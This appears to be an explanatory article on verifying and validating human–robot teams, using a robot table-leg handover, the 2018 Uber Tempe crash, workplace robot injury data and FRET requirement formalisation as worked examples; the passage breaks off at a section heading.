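# Verification and validation of human–robot teams: combining formal models, simulation and field evidence

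## Human–robot teams and the ways of checking them

A human–robot team consists of one or more people and one or more robots whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. Examples are a worker and a robot arm assembling a table, an astronaut and a rover on a geological survey, and a patient and the robot that helps her into a coat. Before such a team starts work, engineers have to show that it is safe and can do its task. They gather evidence by searching mathematical models of the team, running the robot's software against simulated people, and watching real people work with the real robot. This process is commonly called verification and validation, or V&V.

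### What makes a team

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on teams of people and AI systems and found that the word "team" covered five different types, which made them doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. In the definitions they discuss, team members pursue a common goal, and what one member achieves depends on what the others do. This interdependence distinguishes a team from a person using a tool. Hughes and Habli take four levels of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. At the lowest level, members each contribute a share without interacting. At the second, one member has to finish before the next can start. At the third, two members go back and forth, and at the highest, the whole group works on everything at once.

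Passing a part from a robot to a worker belongs to the back-and-forth grade. Each one's move cues the other's next move, so any description of what the robot should do must include what the worker has just done.

Teams also divide authority in different ways. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes supervisory control, where people oversee the robot and step in, from shared decision-making and from independent collaboration, where each side does its own job and passes on information. Teamwork is itself hard to separate from ordinary human–robot interaction. Two researchers selected teamwork requirements from standards and papers, keeping only those that supported coordinated roles, shared responsibility or joint decisions. They agreed on 87% at the first pass, and this distinction was a main source of disagreement.

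### The running example: handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied a handover in which BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body, helps a person assemble a table. Writing out the steps shows that the task requires a good deal of both the person and the robot, though it looks trivial.

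| Stage | What the worker senses and does | What the robot senses and does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gives a signal to begin | Registers the signal, picks up the leg |
| Offer | Sees the leg, hears the announcement | Holds the leg out, announces that it is ready |
| Reply | Answers that he or she is ready too | Registers the answer |
| Grasp | Looks at the leg, takes hold of it, pulls gently | Checks gaze, hand location and pressure |
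| Release | Takes the weight, or gives up and turns away | Opens its hand if all three checks succeed in time; otherwise keeps hold and ends the handover |

The worker decides when the task starts and can abandon it, but only the robot decides when to let go of the leg, and it relies on indirect evidence. A motion-tracking system estimates the direction of the worker's head and the position of their hand. The robot infers the worker's pull from small shifts in the position of its own fingers. Any of these signals may be wrong, and none of them directly measures whether the worker has a firm grip on the leg.

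A robot handing an object to a person has little time to correct a misreading. When two people pass an object between them, the transfer takes about half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023). A giver who lets go too early drops the object, and one who lets go too late ends up pulling against the receiver. The review *Object Handovers* (2020) cites both errors as the reason timing needs coordination. Many robots release the object once the force or displacement exceeds a set threshold. Because a bump can also exceed that threshold, *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026) requires the robot to release only after a firm grasp and to ignore incidental touches.

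### Verification and validation, safety and liveness

Verification checks that a system, or a model of it, meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Engineers often describe verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) defines the difference more precisely, by what an engineer collects information about. Verification uses information about the system itself, while validation uses information about the system in operation with other systems, judged by its users' needs. For a robot that hands over table legs, the most important of those other systems is the worker.

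Suppose a robot is required to open its hand within two seconds after all three sensor checks succeed. An engineer can verify this from a log file. The robot may meet the requirement every time and still fail validation, because a worker in thick gloves pulls too gently for its fingers to detect and is left waiting. The wording of a requirement can also let a robot pass verification but fail validation. Webster and colleagues point out that in their formal model, a handover is successful once the robot has released the object, even though the person may then drop it.

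Requirements are of two kinds, safety and liveness. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never lets go while the worker is not ready. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot eventually hands over the leg if the worker is ready. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, the first kind is written □¬*bad* ("always not bad") and the second ◇*good* ("eventually good").

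A team needs both sorts of requirement. A robot that never opens its hand satisfies the safety requirement but is useless. The survey article *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives the similar example of a self-driving car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road the car would then wait all day.

Safety and liveness requirements also differ in how test evidence can refute them. A single dropped leg refutes the safety requirement "the robot never lets go too early", but no recording, however long, can refute a liveness requirement that something "eventually" happens, because it might still happen after the recording ends. Testers therefore add a deadline to liveness requirements.

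In a handover, whatever makes the robot less likely to let go by mistake also tends to make it slower to let go when it should. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) gives figures for this from a two-handed robot that passes packages to people. The full design uses the recent history of touch on the robot's hands, together with arms that yield to the person's movement. It held on through brief pulls, let go on sustained ones, and made the right choice in 93% of trials. When the timing of the release also counted, its success rate was 92%, compared with 45% for a version without touch sensing and 80% for a version with stiff arms. The version without touch sensing treated accidental movements as attempts to take the package, which is a safety failure. With stiff arms, people sometimes wrenched the package free before the hands had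 finished opening. The full design also let go once when it should have held, because a participant who was not supposed to take the package pulled on it steadily.

### Three ways to check a team

Model checking starts from a formal model and a requirement in temporal logic. The model lists the states that worker and robot can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. A program searches every state the model can reach and reports whether the requirement holds. If the requirement fails, the program prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that ends in the violation. A variant, probabilistic model checking, computes how likely the requirement is to hold. The result covers every possible run of the model, including combinations that no tester would have thought of, but it applies only to the model. The handover model of Webster and colleagues contains no distances or speeds,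 so it cannot show whether the arm moves slowly enough near a person. It represents the worker through a few assumptions, one of which is that the worker never gets bored and leaves. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* considers it a benefit that such assumptions must be written down, since they mark the limits of the guarantee.

Simulation-based testing runs the robot's own control software in a virtual world with simulated physics and a simulated person. A test generator varies what the person does from run to run. Assertion monitors, which are small programs, check whether each run meets a requirement, and a coverage measure records how much of the possible behaviour, or how many of the requirements, the tests have exercised. Coverage matters because a requirement will show no failures if the situation that triggers it never comes up. Engineers get pass rates and a detailed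 log of every failure, but they learn nothing about situations outside the tests, unscripted human reactions, or physics that the simulator leaves out. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a benchmark for simulated handovers, checks that a collision-free path to the handover position exists, that the robot's grip does not block the part of the object the receiver needs, and that the delivery does not touch the receiver's hand. These checks are sensible, but they cannot detect slipping, because the simulator rigidly attaches any object that fits the gripper to the robot once the gripper has closed on it.

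Trials test the real robot with people, using a written protocol and requirements in plain language. They yield counts of what happened, recordings, and participants' opinions, which matter because a requirement such as "users are satisfied" is hard to express in a program. But trials are slow and expensive, and need ethical approval. Webster and colleagues had ten volunteers do ten handovers each. Eight of the volunteers were robotics students, researchers or entrepreneurs. All ten were told to try to succeed, and practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Webster and colleagues therefore present their figure as a success rate within a set of constraints, and do not estimate one for people in general. Trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one handover in 500, the chance that it never appears in 100 independent trials is 0.998^100, or about 82%.

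### Realism against coverage

Methods that reproduce the real team more faithfully can check a smaller share of its possible behaviour. Webster and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and coverability (how much of its own model a method can analyse).

Formal models leave out physical detail mostly because an exhaustive search has to deal with combinations of states, and each added component multiplies their number. A worker with ten possible states and a robot with ten give up to 100 pairs. Three sensors that can each read yes or no raise the number to 800. A clock that counts tenths of a second up to 100 seconds raises it to 800,000, and the model still leaves out the arm, friction and the weight of the leg. Many of these combinations can never occur, which reduces the number to search, but modellers still have to limit the detail they include. Webster and colleagues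 counted time no more finely than tenths of a second to keep the number of states manageable.

With these reductions, their final model had 15,623 states. After about 40 seconds of preparation, the program checked the handover's success rate across all of them in about a twentieth of a second. Each simulated handover took 69 seconds on average, so the 500 they ran amount to nearly ten hours of computing on one machine. They managed 100 handovers with people.

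*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* finds the same order across a wider range of techniques. Synthesis, in which a program generates the robot's controller directly from the requirements, is the most exhaustive. Formal verification comes next, followed by runtime monitoring, in which software checks safety conditions while the robot works and can shut it down or switch it to a safe mode. Testing comes last and is the most realistic, but it provides no guarantees.

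An exhaustive search checks every state of the model, but the model may leave out something that goes wrong in practice. If the model has no state in which the leg slips out of the gripper, the search cannot find a dropped leg.

### From Mars to the workshop

The idea of formally checking a human–robot team came out of space research. Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, asked whether a robot on Mars, interrupted by an astronaut while taking photographs and sent elsewhere, would take the new picture in the right place and return to its old tasks when told to. They proposed to start from Brahms, a language for modelling how people work, then under development at NASA, in which every person and robot is an agent with beliefs and rules for action. They also identified a difficulty that remains in the field: people, unlike software agents,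 do not keep to communication protocols. Bordini, Fisher and Sierhuis (2009) presented the research to the robotics community in a two-page paper, *Formal verification of human-robot teamwork*. Brahms still lacked the exact mathematical meaning that formal verification requires, and Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues set out to supply one in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*. In 2020, Webster, Dennis and colleagues published what they describe as the first formal verification of an astronaut–robot team in Brahms, in *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*. By then several of the same people had turned to robots on Earth through "Trustworthy Robotic Assistants", a British project with teams from Bristol, Liverpool and Hertfordshire. The University of Bristol's *New £1.2 million research project to make robots more trustworthy* (2013) announced the project,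 which was to last three and a half years. Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, laid out its plan: formal verification would compare the design with the specification, simulation would compare the implementation with both, and evaluation by users would validate the result. The project led to corroborative V&V, in which engineers check the same requirement by several methods, trace any disagreement to its cause and correct the models. The first full demonstration was BERT 2's handover, where the results of the three methods at first contradicted each other.

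## Why a correct robot does not make a safe team

BERT 2 lets go of the table leg when its sensor checks show that the worker is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. Even if engineers prove that the program opens the robot's hand only in this case, the leg can still fall, because a worker can look, reach and pull without having a firm grip.

### What a proof about a robot guarantees

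Guarantees about robots that work with people usually have this conditional form. Let *A* be the assumptions about the people and the surroundings, *R* the robot and *G* the requirement. The engineers prove:

*R* and *A* together imply *G*.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, verification researchers check a system only for inputs that fit a written specification. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that the guarantee lapses once an input breaks that specification. For a robot in a team, much of the input is a person's behaviour.

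If the proof is sound, *G* can fail only in runs where *A* is false, so:

P(*G* fails) ≤ P(*A* fails).

If a workstation has 400 handovers a day and the worker pulls on the leg without a firm grip in one of every 200, the proof does not apply to an average of two handovers a day. The leg may or may not drop in those two. To use the bound, engineers need to know how often *A* fails, which they can learn only by observing people.

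A worker may well watch a robot less closely because it rarely makes mistakes, so P(*A* fails) also depends on *R*. Most engineering lacks this complication, as making a bridge stronger does not make the wind blow harder. Engineers who improve a robot can make *A* less likely to hold, and a proof that treats *A* as fixed will not reveal this.

### The robot misreads the person

A person can trigger a sensor by accident, even when engineers treat its signal as intentional. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, mentions a death in which someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform then struck the worker.

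The most detailed record of a misreading comes from a fatal car crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car controlled by its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

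| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar, labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no conflict with the car | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
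| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; begins a one-second hold on braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the hold, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. For most of those 5.6 seconds, the planning software met a sensible requirement to avoid anything it predicted would enter the car's path, but it wrongly predicted that she would not.

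The woman was crossing illegally, but the same rule would have applied to people allowed on the road, such as road workers. Uber also knew that the software's assumption was false. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and it trained operators to expect them.

### The person misreads the robot

A robot arm that is waiting for its next signal can look exactly like one that is switched off. Layne describes a worker who was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when an injection-moulding machine began its automatic cycle, and another who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. In the deaths that US investigators examined closely, nobody had properly shut down the robot and locked its power off.

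Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 and found 41. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A proof that covers normal production, with the worker outside the cage, does not apply to these maintenance tasks.

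The census descriptions are short and seldom include what the worker believed. Some of the workers who died may have thought the robot was off, while others may have known it was on and taken the risk. The first error calls for a clearer display of the robot's state, and the second calls for a lock that workers cannot bypass.

### People adapt

According to *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, people who become familiar with a machine cut corners and pass closer to it, and they may give it less input as their trust in it grows. An assumption about how people behave that was true in the first week of use may therefore be false in the tenth.

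The operator in Tempe spent 34% of her driving time looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a video. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. The NTSB calls such inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system too little. It cites research in which people were worse at detecting a system's failures when failures were rare. But one drive cannot show that the software's reliability caused her inattention, and she had put the phone in place before setting off.

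Experiments give more direct evidence of the cause. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. Every defect was marked in the first three quarters of the session, but five in the last quarter were not. Students in the robot group found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet in the first three quarters, both groups had searched almost all of each image and spent about the same time on it. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people with a robot partner kept looking over the images but paid less attention to what they saw.

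Multiplying the error rates of the team's members would have overstated this team's reliability. The robot's marks missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%, and students working alone missed about 15% of those five. If the students checking after the robot had been equally good at finding those five, about 0.8% of all defects would have escaped both checks. At their actual detection rate, the figure is 1.8%, more than twice as high. The team still did far better than a person working alone, who missed about a fifth of all defects.

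The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the published statistic gives about 0.07. Students signed up through two separately advertised studies, only one of which mentioned a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start. An earlier experiment found no difference in performance between people who filled gift bags alone and those who did so with a robot.

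Trust can also grow for reasons unrelated to how well the robot works. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants took turns with a robot dog in a search task. The dog was either accurate or prone to errors, and either attentive (it followed participants and reacted to what they did) or unresponsive. People trusted the attentive dog even when it was wrong. Designers who make a robot more responsive so that the work runs smoothly may therefore weaken the human checking that their safety argument relies on.

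Shortcuts can be fatal even for experienced workers. In 1984, a die-casting operator entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years of die-casting experience and had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*.

### Control changes hands

In Tempe, neither the software nor the operator was making an emergency stop for one of the last 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had built in this delay because its engineers feared that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres. Whenever a hazard called for very hard or abrupt braking, the software delayed its response for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres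 during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

This design relied on an attentive operator, who the NTSB estimated would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time. But Uber had little reason to assume operators would be attentive. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video recordings of operators.

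The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited the company's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These findings fit the conditional argument, because the operator broke its assumption and the company had neither checked that the assumption held nor provided adequate protection in case it did not.

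When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The system checks part of *A* while the car is driving. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues more generally that when a person and a robot share control, engineers need a measure of whether the person can do the task at that moment, including how tired the person is, to decide when the robot should step in.

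### The robot changes the work

A robot can also harm people by changing the work left for them, even if it never touches them or misreads anything. Amazon's warehouses provide the most data on this, but the headline figures conflict. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that journalists at Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at the others. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022.

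These raw comparisons cannot show what the robots caused, because warehouses with robots may also differ in size, products or production quotas. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) went further, using annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, which force people to miss work, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains that lead to lighter duties.

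With those two percentages, total injuries rise wherever non-severe injuries were originally more than about half as common as severe ones (0.40 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.52). Whether robotic warehouses look safer therefore depends partly on which injuries a study counts. Amazon's lower rate of lost-time incidents is consistent with this pattern. Its lower rate of recordable incidents, a wider category, is less consistent with it, though that figure comes from a later year.

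Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) adds that the increase was especially large in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. This strengthens the case for a causal link, because the sales calendar does not depend on how safe a particular building is. However, Amazon chose which warehouses to automate, so the study is not an experiment. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically exhausting but more repetitive, with targets that were in some cases two to three times higher.

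Robots can also reduce strain. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study that found exposure to robots lowered physical job intensity by 4% and disability by 5%. The outcome depends on how the employer uses the time and effort that the robot saves, and no check of the robot's program covers that decision.

### What injury records show

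Official records cover many more workplaces than any experiment, though in less detail. Layne's census of deaths and the Ohio claims are two examples. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) uses severe injuries that employers reported to the US workplace safety regulator, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* uses Korean accident records.

| Source | Records | Cases | Main findings |
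|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US work deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 78% struck by a robot moving under its own power |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 with stationary robots, mainly finger amputations and fractures of head and torso; 23 with mobile robots, mainly leg and foot fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 57.9% contact with objects or equipment, 20.6% overexertion, 10.6% falls, slips and trips |
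| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | Korean accident records, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 355 in manufacturing |

These records show what kinds of harm occur, but not how risky it is to work with a robot, because they lack the number of people exposed and the hours they worked. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims could also have fallen because fewer insured people worked near robots.

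Suresh and colleagues class 75.7% of the Ohio claims as involving collaboration with a robot. Reviewers made that judgement from descriptions of one to three sentences, and the category included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. The figure therefore does not mean that three quarters of the injuries involved the newer robots designed to work beside people.

### Protection that does not depend on behaviour

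A good objection to this concern with human behaviour is that people can be distracted, mistaken or reckless and still avoid injury if the robot moves slowly, presses lightly and stops before anyone can reach it. Webster and colleagues mention restricting a robot's motion near people as one low-level measure of this kind, and industrial standards limit contact force.

The physics is simple. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so halving its speed leaves a quarter of the energy. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at one metre per second and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Distance can protect people as well. Suppose a person approaches at no more than *v*ₕ, the robot moves at no more than *v*ᵣ, and it needs *t* seconds to detect the person and stop. The robot will be at rest before they meet if it starts to react at a distance of at least:

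*d* = (*v*ₕ + *v*ᵣ) × *t*.

If the person moves at 2 m/s, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and stopping takes 0.4 seconds, the required separation distance is one metre. This calculation assumes that nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s and that the sensor detects everyone. It requires no assumptions about attention, training or intentions, and engineers can test the two it does require with instruments.

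The Tempe crash supports the objection. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with a driver who did not react. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test in which the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

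Physical limits on a moving robot protect people from contact injuries better than any assumption about how people behave. These limits are harder to apply to a heavy industrial robot that needs speed and force to do its job. Factories put such robots in cages and rely on workers to lock off the power before going in, so safety again depends on how people behave.

Limits on contact also leave out a large share of the harm. In Ohio, about 42% of the claims had some other cause, and some of the contact claims involved people who walked into equipment. Overexertion and falls together accounted for 57% of the costs, against 41% for contact, although a few very expensive claims strongly affect these shares. Five falls in construction make up about half the cost of all falls. Limiting the arm's speed does not prevent a back injury from loading parts at twice the old pace, or make an inspector notice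 a defect that the robot has missed.

BERT 2 cannot keep a minimum distance from the worker while handing over a table leg. Limits on speed and force can ensure that its arm does not hurt the worker, but it could still drop the table leg on the worker's foot, because opening its hand takes hardly any speed or force. The limits also do not ensure that the robot lets go once the worker has a firm grip.

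## Turning hazards into requirements that can be checked

Engineers need a requirement about when BERT 2 may let go of a table leg, to rule out the robot dropping it on the worker's foot. They can write one only if somebody has already thought of that accident. Hazard analysis is the organised search for such accidents. Engineers turn each hazard into a requirement in English, and then into a form that a program or an observer can check, but the meaning can change at each step.

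### Looking for hazards with guide words

In one common kind of hazard analysis, engineers list the steps of a task and combine each step with a few guide words, which are general ways for a step to go wrong. A version for software called SHARD uses five: omission, commission (the step happens when it should not), early, late and value (the step happens, but with the wrong content). Applied to one step by the worker and one by the robot, they could give these results for the table-leg handover:

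| Guide word | The worker pulls on the leg | The robot opens its hand |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The worker holds the leg but never pulls | The hand stays shut while the worker pulls |
| Commission | The worker bumps the leg, which feels like a pull | The hand opens with nobody holding the leg |
| Early | The worker pulls before getting a firm grip | The hand opens before the worker has taken the weight |
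| Late | The worker pulls after the robot has stopped waiting | The worker tugs, and the leg comes free with a jerk |
| Value | The worker pulls too gently for the robot to detect | The hand opens only partly, and the leg catches |

An analysis of the robot's steps alone could miss everything in the worker's column.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) represents a task as a series of messages between person and robot, including physical ones such as grasping a handle. The analyst applies guide words to every message from either side, and to the conditions that must hold before, during and after the task. One of the robots in the study helps patients stand up, and must be in front of the patient to do so. Applying the guide word "no" to that condition identifies a hazard, since a patient who tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place may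 fall.

In three robot projects, analysts using the method worked through between about 1,000 and 2,500 possible deviations and identified 16 to 28 hazards, in less than half a month of work per project. They found every hazard that an earlier expert workshop had found, and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. All three projects were from Guiochet's own laboratory, and nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare the results with. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard.

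Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysed a two-armed robot that helps people into jackets and shoes. They applied the five guide words only to the robot's steps, and found that this suited the software but treated the human side superficially. They analysed the user's errors with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. They report 41 hazards from user errors and 105 from robot errors. The 105 is 21 steps times five guide words, and includes about 25 combinations that the analysts marked as not applicable, so these totals do not mean that the robot is the greater danger.

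Delgado Bellamy and colleagues rated each hazard by the harm it could do, from "annoyance" (the user waits or gets distracted) to "high" (a sprain or worse). Forgetting the words that start the task is an annoyance, while wandering into the path of the robot's arm is a high hazard. They also point out that an emergency stop, the usual remedy in industry, can hurt someone the robot is dressing or helping to balance. Their analysis did not cover harm to pets or relatives nearby. They suggest adding a guide word such as "periodically" for harm that builds up through repetition, for example when too much help makes a user dependent.

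### What requirements for teamwork cover

Hazard analysis yields requirements only for accidents that the analysts imagined. Engineers can look for omissions by comparing their list with what other projects have required. Mavridou and colleagues built their taxonomy for this purpose, sorting 361 teamwork requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six broad categories with 21 subcategories. They then tried it on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields from healthcare to defence.

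| Category | What its requirements are about | First 361 | Next 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Showing each side the other's state | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and who may change it | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, alerts and explanations that guide a choice | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and handling failures | 61 | 60 |
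| Team performance monitoring | Tracking how well the members are working | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What the robot can do, and the person's power to overrule it | 76 | 104 |

Of the 448 new requirements, 412 (92%) fitted a subcategory. The other 36 fitted one of the six categories but none of its subcategories. Of these, 21 concerned the robot's social manner and keeping people engaged, nine concerned explainability and people's acceptance of the robot, and six concerned the robot's performance. Those six did not fit because the taxonomy had a subcategory for monitoring the person but none for monitoring the robot. It lacked one because none of the first 361 requirements covered the subject.

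The fact that every requirement fitted one of the six categories is weak evidence for the taxonomy, because a category as wide as "team capabilities and authority" can fit almost any requirement, and Mavridou and colleagues did the sorting themselves. The nearly empty subcategories are more useful to an engineer. Among the 448 requirements, one dealt with recovery from failure, three with starting or restarting the system, four with overriding it or shutting it down, and none with a robot reporting that it cannot handle a problem. Only 15 dealt with monitoring the person's performance, although the Tempe crash shows how much can depend on it. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a real gap in how people specify teams. Part of the gap may exist because general machine-safety rules, which they did not count as teamwork, already cover some shutdowns.

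### From 146 requirements to 117

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started with 146 English requirements that earlier researchers had derived from the dressing robot's hazard analysis. They rewrote all of them using FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer types a requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic.

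A FRETISH sentence has up to seven parts in a fixed order: scope (the mode in which the requirement applies), condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. If an engineer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline, as Pressburger, Katis and colleagues explain in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*. Four of the dressing requirements have no stated timing.

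Over ten weeks, two researchers rewrote the 146 English requirements as 117 different formal ones. They spent about ten hours asking an expert on robot-assisted dressing what vague phrases meant, and that expert and a FRET specialist checked every result. The researchers split requirements that contained several demands. One, about a user blocking the robot's path, became three: pause and remind the user to keep still, warn a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop if a collision threatens. Other requirements were duplicates. The one about pausing, for example, was identical to one that came from a different hazard at a different stage of dressing.

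Different requirements can produce the same formula. One English requirement was that the robot should listen for the user's voice while it is talking, and another was that it should stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which required the robot to stop talking once it had detected speech, so the requirement to listen was lost. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore link each formula to every hazard and English sentence it came from.

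The most common timings were "immediately", in 44 of the 117 requirements, and "before", in 38. Together they account for 70.1%. Only ten requirements set a time limit with "within". In the four earlier projects described in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense for a team, because the robot has to react to what a person does and both have to act in the right order. But the 117 requirements come from one robot and one task, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not generalise from them.

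### Reading one requirement aloud

One of the hazards is that the user wanders in front of the robot and blocks its camera, so that the robot no longer knows where the user is. The English requirement is: "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion." In FRETISH it becomes:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With *L* for "tracking is lost" and *S* for "motion is stopped", FRET translates this into:

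G((¬*L* ∧ X *L*) → X *S*) ∧ (*L* → *S*)

G means "at every time point" and is another way of writing the □ used in the first section, just as F is another way of writing ◇. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "at the next time point" and → means "if … then". The first half of the formula means that, at every time point, if tracking is not lost but is lost at the next point, motion is stopped at that next point. The second half covers the start and means that if tracking is lost at the first time point, motion is stopped at that point.

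Read this slowly and a gap appears. The formula applies only at the moment when tracking is lost. It allows the following run:

| Time point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking lost? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motion stopped? | No | Yes | No | No |

The arm stops at point 1 and starts moving again at point 2, while the robot still cannot locate the user. A model checker would accept this unless another requirement keeps the arm still. Beginning the sentence with "whenever" instead of "upon" would rule it out, because the formula would become G(*L* → *S*), which means "at every time point, if tracking is lost, motion is stopped."

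Pressburger and colleagues encountered the same feature of FRETISH when writing requirements for an aircraft that slows from winged flight to a hover. They stated when the aircraft must change from one flight mode to the next, but not that it must otherwise stay in its current mode. The requirements therefore allowed it to jump straight from winged flight to hovering on its rotors.

The dressing robot must have dressed the user correctly before it counts the task as complete. With *D* for "correctly dressed" and *C* for "complete", FRET writes this as *D* V ¬*C*, where V stands for "releases". The formula means "The task is not complete, up to and including the time point when the user is correctly dressed." A robot that never dresses anyone and never counts the task as complete satisfies this, so each of the 38 "before" requirements also needs a liveness requirement.

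### "Immediately", "timely" and "high accuracy"

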